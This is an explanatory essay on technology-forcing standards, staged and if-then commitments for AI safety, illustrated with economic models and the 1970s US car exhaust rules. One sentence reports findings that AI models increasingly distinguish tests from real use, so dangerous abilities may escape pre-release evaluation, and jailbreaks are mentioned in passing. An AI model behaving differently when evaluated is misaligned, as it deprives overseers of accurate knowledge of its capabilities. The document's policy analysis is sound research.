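# Technology-forcing standards and staged commitments as ways to induce AI safety innovation

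## Two ways to demand safety measures that do not yet exist

Most safety regulation requires measures that already exist, but regulators occasionally want something that nobody has invented. One way to get it is a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when lawmakers adopt it, set so that firms will develop technology that can. The American car exhaust limits of 1970 are the usual example. Another way is a staged commitment, a duty that starts modestly and tightens on fixed dates, after reviews, or when a stated condition is met. A law can impose one, or a company can adopt one voluntarily, as the AI company Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

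Companies left alone tend to invent too few safety measures, because a company that pays for safety usually keeps only part of the benefit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither buy nor sell it. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

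*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the incentive formally. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then choose how much extra safety training to do and, finally, how much to sell. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider gains from a safer model only through the fee, and the agencies keep some of the gain, so the provider may spend less than would be best for the industry's profit or for market welfare. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with each other. In the model, a legal minimum raises spending on safety, but a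 strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy confines the model to lower-impact errors and leaves catastrophes out. There is a second restriction, in the equation for an agency's unit cost:

c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the effective number of examples in the safety training, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how fast that penalty shrinks as n grows. More data always shrinks the penalty, along a curve of known shape, so a firm can improve safety by buying more data. Nobody has such a curve for the gravest risks. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals ("jailbreaks"). *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called reliable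 refusal an open problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found no perfectly reliable combination of safeguards.

Research into open problems has its own market failure, because a firm pays for the research upfront and its rivals can use much of what it learns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research is probably undersupplied for this reason. This is an inference from the general economics of research, not a measurement, though it is hard to see why AI safety would be an exception.

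The regulator, meanwhile, does not know what is achievable. Under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may collect data from industries on their emissions, control technologies and costs. It therefore depends on the firms it regulates for much of what it knows. Those firms can only report on technology they have, and their own engineers are also guessing about a device that nobody has built yet.

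### Four rules on one scale

The two approaches are less far apart than the definitions suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert testers can get today's chatbots to give dangerous advice about weapons in 20 of every 100 attempts. A regulator would like the figure to be 1 in 10,000, which no developer can manage. It could write any of these rules:

| Rule | What the regulator fixes today | What it leaves open |
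|---|---|---|
| Fixed distant target | 1 in 10,000 from 2032 | The method |
| Phased dates | 10 in 100 from 2028, 1 in 100 from 2030, 1 in 10,000 from 2032 | The method |
| Tightening after reviews | 15 in 100 from 2028, with a review every two years that may lower the limit | The method and every later limit |
| If-then rule | 1 in 10,000 once a chatbot can guide a novice through building a weapon | The method and the date |

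The fixed target is the purest form of technology forcing, and the rule with reviews is the plainest staged commitment. Phased dates belong to both families because the early steps are achievable with known technology and the last one is not. The if-then rule eventually requires something as far beyond known technology as the fixed target does, though it looks lenient because it requires nothing of today's weaker models. Events determine when its requirement takes effect.

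The condition in an if-then rule is usually a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stricter safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment version, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model until it can. This version comes from an advocate who helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it. Its main argument is the political one that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who think such models will never arrive can agree to the same rule, since the second group expects it to require little of them beyond testing.

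Someone has to notice when a model crosses the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Simpler triggers also have problems. Some existing rules set the trigger by how much computing power went into training a model, but developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power when the model answers.

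A rule that tightens after reviews does not need a trigger specified in advance. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) leans towards open-ended standards that leave regulators discretion and do not specify exactly what information must arrive before they act, provided the standards keep up with what the systems can do. But under such a rule, a firm cannot tell what it will have to meet in six years. It may also learn to hold back, because its incentive to improve weakens if doing well this year leads the regulator to demand more next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

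Some further terms apply to all four rules. The lead time is the period between when a requirement is adopted and when it becomes binding. An escape clause lets someone delay, relax or buy out a requirement under stated conditions. Credibility is how likely firms think the regulator is to enforce a requirement if nobody meets it. AI developers also use the term "forcing function" for a commitment that makes an organisation prioritise safety work it would otherwise postpone.

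### Fixing the result or fixing the method

All the rules in the table are performance standards, which set the required result and let the firm choose the method. A technology standard prescribes the method or the equipment. For chatbots, one might require every developer to train its models to refuse certain requests, whether or not that training works.

Technology forcing nearly always uses performance standards, because a regulator cannot prescribe a device nobody has thought of. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016) describes how the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits that no existing technology could meet and left firms free to develop a device or license one. But many performance standards do not force new technology. The EPA explains that American states set emission limits for factories by considering the performance and cost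 of technology, and that they require "reasonably available" controls for existing plants. A factory can meet such a limit with equipment already on the market.

American courts have let regulators go much further. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), a power company objected that a state could shut down a plant for missing a limit that no feasible commercial technology could meet. The Supreme Court upheld the law. In Johnson's summary, states could set unfeasible limits where they were needed to meet national air quality standards. A different part of the Act requires that the technology behind a limit be "adequately demonstrated". According to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA's Long History of Forward Looking Standards Under Section 111*, a federal appeals court decided within a few years that a limit can satisfy this requirement even if no existing plant can comply yet.

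A performance standard also needs a test. Johnson notes that the American rules specified a testing protocol along with each limit, and an engineer can measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile. AI has no test as settled as that. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to. A regulator who wants to force the invention of safety technology for AI may therefore have to force the invention of the test too.

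### Acting without probabilities

A bet on a fair coin is a known risk. If the bet costs 1 dollar and pays 3 dollars on heads, the average gain is 50 cents a toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin many times. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the model that produces them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, also counts disagreement over how to value the outcomes as a source of deep uncertainty.

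Technology forcing runs into this quickly. Take the fixed target for 2032 and suppose that success would be worth 100 to society, while failure would cost 50 in closed businesses and lost products (these numbers are invented too). If p is the probability that somebody finds a method in time, the average result is

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

which is positive when p is above one third. Now let one group of engineers put p at 0.05 and another at 0.8. The first group's answer is −42.5 and the second's is +70, and there is no long run of similar attempts from which to settle who is right. The 100 is a guess as well, since it depends on how bad the hazard would have been. And p is not independent of the rule, because firms that believe in a deadline search harder. Analysts have developed methods for such choices, most of which look for policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures.

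Waiting for better numbers can make a technology harder to change, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 and now known as the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in a sentence that Johnson quotes. By the time the need is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is expensive and slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that legal institutions move more slowly than technology does, so the period when change is easy may pass before a legislature has drafted a law. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed.

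How hard it is to change a technology later is debatable. Johnson thinks Collingridge overstated the difficulty, because engineers have remade the car since the 1970s in ways nobody at the time imagined. But the car had already been in mass use for half a century by then, and a technology that people can change after fifty years may do a lot of damage in the meantime. The objection therefore weakens the case for early action but doesn't remove it.

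Under Collingridge's dilemma, a regulator who sets a fixed, distant target acts on a guess while change is still easy. A regulator who sets a rule with reviews relies on still having the power to tighten it once the knowledge arrives. This is closer to Collingridge's own advice to move in small steps and keep decisions easy to correct. An if-then rule is meant to combine early action with later knowledge by settling the duty now and letting later evidence determine when it applies, though it is uncertain whether anyone will honour it at that point.

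### Developers, safeguards and safety cases

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition covers possible dangers because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows whether the danger is real. They concede that the definition is too loose to put in a statute. Although several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, they concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

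A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk from an AI model, such as training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its users or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. To make one, a developer has to show that the safeguards are enough, which is harder than listing them. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A law that required a safety case with such assurances today would be a technology-forcing standard, even if it didn't mention any new technology.

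### Questions to ask of each case

Regulators have tried versions of these rules on cars, power stations, refrigerants and diesel engines, and AI developers have tried some on themselves. We can compare these attempts by asking the same four questions about each.

1. How far did the demand lie beyond known technology? A limit that a prototype has already met in a laboratory is a different thing from one that nobody knows how to approach.
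2. Did firms believe that the regulator would enforce it? The hard case is the one where every firm fails together, since enforcement may then mean shutting down an industry.
3. Who did the inventing? It may have been the regulated firms, their suppliers, newcomers or publicly funded researchers. In AI the answer often rests on what the developers have chosen to publish about themselves.
4. What happened when firms missed the target? The regulator may have closed plants, collected fees, moved the date or dropped the requirement, and firms facing the next deadline will have seen which.

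## How a future requirement changes what a firm invests in

A firm that faces a distant requirement can pay for research now or wait to see whether the regulator backs down. A small model shows what the choice depends on. Its numbers are invented, and sums are in millions of dollars.

### When research pays

The firm can spend R on research that succeeds with probability p. If the research succeeds, the firm complies with the rule at a cost of c. If nobody succeeds, the regulator enforces the rule anyway with probability q, which is the rule's credibility. Enforcement costs the firm L in fines, lost sales or closure. If the regulator backs down, the firm pays nothing.

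A firm that does no research expects to pay qL. A firm that does the research expects to pay

R + pc + (1 − p)qL

The research is the cheaper option when

p(qL − c) > R

Suppose L = 1000, c = 200, R = 100 and p = 0.5. The firm invests only if 0.5(1000q − 200) exceeds 100, which means q, the chance of enforcement, must be above 0.4. It will wait if it sees a 30% chance of enforcement and start work if it sees a 50% chance.

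This condition is equivalent to qL > c + R/p. The expected penalty has to exceed the cost of complying plus R/p, the average cost of a success including failed attempts. In the example, the expected penalty has to exceed 200 + 200 = 400.

A more distant target lowers p. If p is only 0.1, the right-hand side rises to 1200, which is more than L, and the firm won't invest even if it is certain that the regulator will enforce the rule. With these numbers, research is never worthwhile when p is below 0.125. If a regulator sets a target too far beyond known technology, firms may therefore spend their money on lobbying or on preparing to leave the market. Each firm has to guess p, so under deep uncertainty two firms with the same costs may respond to the same rule in opposite ways.

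### Why a harsher penalty can be less credible

Raising L can reduce research if it makes the regulator less likely to impose the penalty. Suppose the regulator threatens to close any firm that misses the target, so that L is 3000. The firm then invests if q is above about 0.13. But a regulator who would probably collect a moderate penalty may hesitate to close an industry. If q drops to 0.1, the expected penalty is 300, which is below the 400 needed, so the firm does not invest. A fee of 500 that firms are 95% sure of having to pay gives an expected penalty of 475, which is enough for the firm to invest.

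Kleit (1988), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled this problem in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*. In his model, a legislature sets a standard, and a regulatory bureau always wants to enforce it because the bureau's budget depends on the legislators who wrote the rule. The head of government cares about the welfare of the whole country and would rather grant relief if firms have not made the investments needed to comply, but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the bureau. Firms do not know whether they face a head of government who will overrule it. They can invest early or comply at the last minute, which generally costs more. A carmaker, for example, can comply at the last minute by restricting which models it sells.

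Kleit calculated that if last-minute compliance costs the same as early investment, firms stop complying once they think there is more than a 54.5% chance that the head of government is able to intervene. If last-minute compliance costs six times as much, that threshold falls to 42.6%, and at higher costs it hardly changes. A higher cost of last-minute compliance hurts the firm, but it also makes enforcement more painful for the government, and in this range the effect on the government matters more.

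Because the game has two rounds, the government has a reason to be firm. If it grants relief in the first round, firms learn that it can, and they do no early work in the second. A government that cares little about the second round, perhaps because an election is close, has less reason to refuse relief. When Kleit made the government value the second round at about a fifth of the first, the 54.5% ceiling dropped to 20%. Kleit concluded that a government may have to be "less 'reasonable'" for firms to believe it.

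In this model, a firm that decides to miss the standard misses it by a lot, because a near miss would not bring relief. When every firm falls far short, a regulator who depends on the industry for information can't easily tell whether the target was impossible or the firms chose to miss it. American carmakers asked for relief from fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and Kleit notes that the government granted it only as the model years in question began, when it was too late for the carmakers to develop anything.

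However, a future requirement need not be fully credible to change what a firm invests in. In the first example, any credibility above 0.4 was enough. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* goes further and argues that in some settings a government does best to make regulation possible but not certain. Such a threat can be time-consistent, meaning the government still wants to follow the policy when the date arrives.

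### When success brings a tougher rule

So far the rule has stayed the same after a success. With a ratchet effect, success also carries an expected future cost, d, from the tougher rule that may follow. The firm now invests when

p(qL − c − d) > R

An easy project might have L = 300, q = 0.9, c = 60, R = 30 and p = 0.8. If d is zero, the left side is 0.8 × (270 − 60) = 168, far above the research cost of 30. If d is 180, the left side is 0.8 × (270 − 60 − 180) = 24, which is below 30, so the firm stops investing even though it would probably have succeeded and could easily have afforded to comply.

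The size of d depends on how much the firm's success changes the chance of a tougher rule. Suppose the tougher rule would cost the firm 200, and the regulator is 95% likely to impose it after a success and 5% likely after a failure. Success then raises the chance by 90 percentage points, so d is 0.9 × 200 = 180.

A schedule announced in advance removes d. If the second limit arrives in 2030 whatever happens in 2028, the firm pays that limit's cost of 200 whether or not it does the research. It can't avoid the second limit by failing to meet the first, as it can under discretionary tightening.

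This works only to the extent that firms believe the schedule. If the firm thinks that failure in 2028 would reduce the chance of the 2030 limit from 95% to 50%, d is 0.45 × 200 = 90. The left side is then 96, so the firm would still invest. A partly believed schedule can be enough when the research is cheap and likely to succeed, but it may not be enough for a harder project.

A rule that tightens after reviews is the most exposed to the ratchet effect, because reviewers naturally look at what the best firm has achieved. They could look only at new evidence about the hazard, which no firm's safety research affects, but then they would ignore useful evidence about what is feasible. An if-then rule avoids part of the problem because the stricter duty depends on what the model can do, so a developer does not bring it closer by finding a better safeguard. But the developer gains by not discovering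 that its model has crossed the threshold, so it has an incentive to hold back on testing rather than on safety research.

### Holding back together

The probability of enforcement, q, depends on what other firms do. If no firm has a working device, enforcing the requirement may shut down an industry, but once one firm has a device, the regulator can point to that firm and insist that the others comply.

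Return to the first example, with two identical firms. Suppose q is 0.3 if neither firm has a device and 0.9 if the other firm has one. The expected cost to each firm is then:

| | The other firm does research | The other firm does none |
|---|---|---|
| This firm does research | 500 | 350 |
| This firm does none | 600 | 300 |

If a firm expects its rival to do research, it should do research too, since that costs it 500 rather than 600. If it expects its rival to do none, it should also do none. Both outcomes are stable, but each firm pays 300 when both hold back and 500 when both invest. The firms can end up holding back without conspiring, though a conspiracy would make that outcome more certain. In 1969 the American government accused carmakers of conspiring over exhaust controls. Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, found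 several possible investment outcomes of this sort when firms anticipate command-and-control rules, under which the government directly orders firms to cut pollution. Market-based policies, such as pollution taxes and permits, removed this uncertainty.

Earlier work by Yao (1988), *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled an industry that chooses its research jointly while the regulator does not know how inventive it could be. The industry then has a reason to invest too little. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes Yao's regulator as unable to commit to a standard, but Kleit, citing a 1985 draft, lists Yao among economists who assume that the government can commit. The difference matters for policy because if firms underinvest even when the regulator can commit, a credible commitment alone won't solve the problem.

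*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) examines firms that refuse to make an irreversible investment so that the regulator has to cancel the rule. It shows that an emissions tax alone may not prevent this. Tradeable pollution permits can, with every firm investing and the government still willing to impose the rule. This is probably because firms that invested can sell permits to firms that did not, so the government can cap pollution without closing the firms that did not invest. Permits can work even if nobody trades them, and an absence of trade may mean that every firm has cleaned up. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) studies schemes for the same problem in which taxes pay for subsidies.

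Tradable permits, like those used for sulphur, would be hard to adapt to the worst AI risks. A ton less sulphur from one plant can offset an extra ton from another, but if one company's model helps someone build a weapon, a rival's model that refuses to help doesn't offset that harm.

### Suppliers and rivals who gain from the rule

Even if regulated firms jointly hold back from research, one firm that profits from the rule can undermine their restraint. A supplier that makes control devices and sells none of the regulated product pays neither c nor L. If it invents the device and the regulator then enforces the rule, it earns a profit of s. With R = 100, p = 0.5 and a 90% chance of enforcement once a device exists, research is worthwhile for the supplier if 0.5 × 0.9 × s exceeds 100, which requires s to be above about 222. The chance of enforcement if nobody succeeds does not affect the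 supplier's decision. Its success also raises q for every regulated firm, including those that were hoping for relief.

A regulated firm can gain in a similar way if the rule hurts its rivals more than itself. Puller built a model to weigh this motive, known as raising rivals' costs, against the ratchet effect. In the model, the regulator sets a standard, firms do research that lowers the cost of meeting it, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the firms compete for customers. Puller used a single set of invented costs to compare a regulator who can commit to the original standard with one who can't.

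| Industry and regulator | Level of innovation | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator can commit | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, regulator cannot commit | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator can commit | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator cannot commit | 0.08 | 99% |

The monopolist facing a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance does no research, because any success would bring a stricter standard. With two firms, the loss from this lack of commitment nearly disappears, because a firm that holds back risks its rival innovating, bringing on a stricter standard and leaving it with higher costs.

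This depends on the innovator keeping most of its technology to itself. In Puller's example, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each firm's technology spills over to the other, and to zero when 80% does. AI safety research probably spills over a lot, so rivalry between AI developers may protect less against the ratchet effect than the table suggests.

Puller found that when one firm's compliance costs were moderately higher than the other's, the low-cost firm innovated more if the regulator could not commit to a standard in advance. It innovated heavily to bring about a standard that would drive its rival out of the market. The regulator accepted the resulting monopoly because the benefits of the cleaner product outweighed the harm from lost competition. When the cost gap was very large and the regulator could not commit, it chose not to regulate at all.

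An emissions tax reverses both motives. As abatement gets cheaper, the best tax rate falls, so a firm that innovates lowers its own tax bill. It also lowers its rivals' bills, which makes innovation less attractive.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that research always produces a known result and that everyone knows everyone else's costs. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the equations and numbers chosen. Puller supported the theory mainly with examples and called for statistical tests of it. In one example, DuPont supported limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. In another, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag accused Whirlpool of seeking an advantage.

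The oil company Unocal is the most detailed case. It researched cleaner petrol in the late 1980s and applied for a patent in December 1990. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator results suggesting that refiners could change certain properties of petrol fairly cheaply. That November the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent claims, which Unocal had not disclosed. In January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, Unocal announced that it would collect royalties. Courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The regulator got a cleaner fuel and evidence that it was feasible, but its standard also allowed Unocal to claim royalties from other refiners.

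Carmakers and refiners set up a joint research project on cleaner petrol in 1989, and Unocal ran its own research alongside it. Puller argues that a joint project is less likely to be used to suppress technology if members can also work independently. It would make sense for AI developers that pool their safety research to allow independent work too.

### Voluntary promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether a regulator should punish all risky development or only broken promises. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. At each step, a developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. Skipping them creates a probability r of a disaster in which that developer loses everything it has earned.

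The prize is so large that other costs hardly matter. Two careful developers share it. Two careless ones also share it but finish sooner, so each earns s times as much per unit of time, and keeps it with probability 1 − r. The pair is better off being careful when

s(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/s

Careful behaviour spreads by itself only at a higher risk, r > 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer that races a careful one can take the whole prize. With s = 1.5, the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Both developers do better by taking risks when r is below 0.33, and careful behaviour spreads by itself when r is above 0.78. Between those values, both would gain from being careful, but careless behaviour spreads.

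Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Either a rival or an outside institution could punish an offender by slowing it down, though a rival also lost some speed by doing so. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher little or not at all, and applied to all risk-taking, it also suppressed much of the risk-taking in the low-risk range, where the pair would have gained from speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know r and s in advance.

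The alternative is to let developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks its promise faces punishment, but one that declines to promise may take risks freely. In the simulations, developers that openly declined dominated at low risk. Developers that promised, kept their word and punished those that broke theirs dominated in the lower part of the middle range. At higher risks, developers took precautions without needing a promise.

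The promise works in the middle range because it is conditional. Developers willing to commit skip precautions when the rival refuses, so the rival gains no head start by refusing. The punishment for breaking the promise still has to be severe enough, because when it was inefficient, developers who promised and then cheated began to appear. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though weaker sanctions led to less safety in the middle range.

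These results support voluntary commitments only if someone can detect and punish a broken promise, so they don't extend to a company that can rewrite its own promise without penalty. A more serious problem is that a disaster in the model destroys only the risk-taker's own gains, so "better for both" leaves out everyone else. If a disaster also harmed the public, caution would be worth requiring at lower values of r, and the freedom to decline would look much worse. Developers in the model also learn by copying those who do well over many races, which is a poor guide to a disaster that might happen once. Because the precautions already exist at a known price, the model can show when companies will use safety measures but not when they will invent them.

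### A weak floor that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a modest first requirement could make a product less safe. In the paper's model, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the model maker invests in safety, and the specialist adds more. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

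The effect is easiest to see with the numbers that the authors use in their simplest example, where all costs and revenue are scaled to 1. Suppose the companies split revenue equally. The payoffs then follow from the equations:

| Rule | Safety after the model maker's work | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
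| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A legal minimum of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product slightly less safe, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that level. The model maker knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops investing and leaves all the investment to the specialist, which barely breaks even.

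Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies get some of the revenue, some minimum imposed on the specialist alone will backfire in this way. Only a minimum below the level of safety the product would have reached without regulation can do so. They also solved 49,686 games, over a grid of rules and revenue splits, in a version where companies also invest in performance. Backfiring again appeared when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

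The last row of the table is better for everyone. Each company would agree to do more if it could trust the other to do the same, but without a rule the specialist gains by cutting back once the model maker has invested. The law makes the promise enforceable, which gives companies a reason to ask for regulation even if they care only about profit.

The model assumes that enforcement is certain, so q is in effect 1. As in Han and colleagues' model, companies don't have to invent anything. The model also treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure, and assumes that customers pay for all of it. Customers are unlikely to pay much for protection against harms to strangers. Without that revenue, companies would invest less in safety before any requirement, so a low minimum would be more likely to exceed what they already do.

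The result still suggests that if a staged rule first places a duty only on the businesses that adapt AI models, the companies that build those models may do less about safety until a later stage raises the minimum. A regulator could reduce this risk by placing a duty on both from the start. Otherwise, the regulator would need to know how safe the products would have been without the rule, which is hard to find out once companies start responding to it.

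## American car exhaust limits, 1970–1981

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required new American cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Carmakers missed the deadlines for all three pollutants, and the 1981 limit for nitrogen oxide allowed two and a half times as much as the original. The law is nonetheless known as a case of technology forcing that worked, because cars eventually became cleaner than it required.

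### Rules tied to existing technology

In 1951 A. J. Haagen-Smit, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, showed that car exhaust was a major cause of smog in Southern California. Four years later the big carmakers set up a joint research committee. According to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a history written for the American transport department, the committee's researchers had identified the catalytic converter as the most promising remedy by 1957. The converter is a canister in the exhaust system whose contents help turn pollutants into harmless gases. The researchers warned readers not to expect one on a car soon.

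Events in California in 1964 suggest that carmakers could move faster than they claimed. The state could require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical devices existed at a reasonable cost. In March the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of chemical companies and parts makers. In August the carmakers announced that they could manage the 1966 models. They retuned their engines, and most added an air pump. As in the supplier model of the previous section, an outsider's device made enforcement more likely, but here the carmakers did not buy the outsiders' converters.

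From 1965 the federal government could limit car exhaust, but only as far as existing technology allowed. The cabinet secretary in charge of the early rules told Congress in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand" (quoted in Leventhal 1973, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the appeal court's main opinion on the 1970 limits). Tying limits to existing technology invites a ratchet effect, since every better device that firms reveal makes a stricter limit lawful.

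In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of exhaust controls. The carmakers settled by consent decree, a court-approved agreement that ends a case without a trial, so no court ruled on whether they had conspired.

Some people in the industry wanted stronger rules. Phil Myers, president of the carmakers' engineering society, spoke up for the 1970 Act, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. He argued that individual buyers would not pay extra for a cleaner car, so the government had to shape the market.

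### What the 1970 Act required

Congress based the limits on the cut in emissions it wanted rather than on what carmakers could do. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides, and cars had to meet them for five years or 50,000 miles.

The Act became law on December 31, 1970, and the 1975 models would start leaving the factories in 1974. Carmakers needed about two years before that to prepare tools and production lines, which left less than two years to settle on a design, although they could keep refining it while the factories tooled up. They could build on the converters that chemical companies had been making for years for mining machinery and other uses, but nobody had shown that a converter could keep a car within the new limits for 50,000 miles.

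If a car model failed, the EPA could refuse to certify it for sale. The Act also let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if it found that a delay was essential to the public interest and that the company had made "all good faith efforts" and had shown that the technology was not available. Congress commissioned a continuing study from the National Academy of Sciences, and the EPA could not grant a suspension if that study or other evidence indicated that the technology was available.

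The good-faith condition guarded against a tactic in Kleit's model, in which a firm that decides to miss a standard misses it by a lot to win relief. Under the 1970 Act, a firm that had done no research was not entitled to relief, though this safeguard depended on the EPA being able to tell a real effort from a show of one. The condition also gave the EPA a reason to find out what was technically possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies how the assessments and hearings that the agency ran between 1972 and 1975 produced information for regulated firms, their suppliers and consumer advocates, as well as for the agency itself.

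### The oxidation catalyst and unleaded petrol

Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide are both products of incomplete burning. An oxidation catalyst finishes the job after the gases have left the engine. The exhaust passes over ceramic pellets or through a ceramic honeycomb coated with platinum, or with platinum and palladium. On the hot metal surface, carbon monoxide combines with oxygen:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

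Hydrocarbons react similarly to form carbon dioxide and water. The metal speeds up the reactions without being consumed, so a thin coating can in principle last for years. The engine has to leave enough oxygen in the exhaust, or a pump has to add some.

Refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, but lead compounds in the exhaust coat the catalyst's metal and stop it working. Although the 1957 researchers already knew that these compounds were "notorious catalyst poisons", they thought it more practical to develop a catalyst that resisted lead than to remove the lead from the exhaust.

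In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead a gallon generally available by July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the start of the American lead phase-down to 1974, when EPA rules required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. Oil companies disagreed about how little lead was possible. Amoco told the EPA that a maximum of 0.07 grams would give average levels of 0.02 to 0.03, while Texaco doubted it could deliver petrol to service stations at less than 0.07. Carmakers could not have arranged the supply of this petrol themselves, so a limit on cars could force catalysts into use only if the regulator also had power over the oil industry.

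### One passing car out of 500

Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA had 60 days to decide. It held more than two weeks of hearings and collected results from 500 test vehicles, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by makers of catalysts and other control devices.

One car, Chrysler number 333, met the limits. It had not covered 50,000 miles, and it passed only if the EPA left out some high readings, which the agency blamed on engine faults unrelated to the catalyst. No vehicle with any applicant's complete planned 1975 system had reached 50,000 miles.

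William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the suspension in May. He did not claim that the cars already complied, but predicted that they could, using this formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Whether a car was predicted to meet the limit depended heavily on the deterioration factor, the ratio of its emissions at 50,000 miles to those at 4,000 miles. For Ford, the EPA calculated a factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, meaning that the car would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons a mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit, and the Academy's would predict 0.75, nearly twice the limit. According to Leventhal, the EPA never explained why there would be no deterioration.

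The prediction for General Motors was weaker still. The company had concentrated on a different type of catalyst, so the EPA took exhaust readings from a car without a converter and calculated what they would be with one made by Engelhard, a precious metals company. The data on Engelhard's converters came mainly from Fords.

The National Academy had concluded in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but that the larger manufacturers might possibly be able to comply if low-lead petrol was on sale, if owners replaced the catalyst and had other maintenance done, and if the EPA averaged emissions across the cars produced. The carmakers relied on the first finding, and the EPA used the second to support its refusal.

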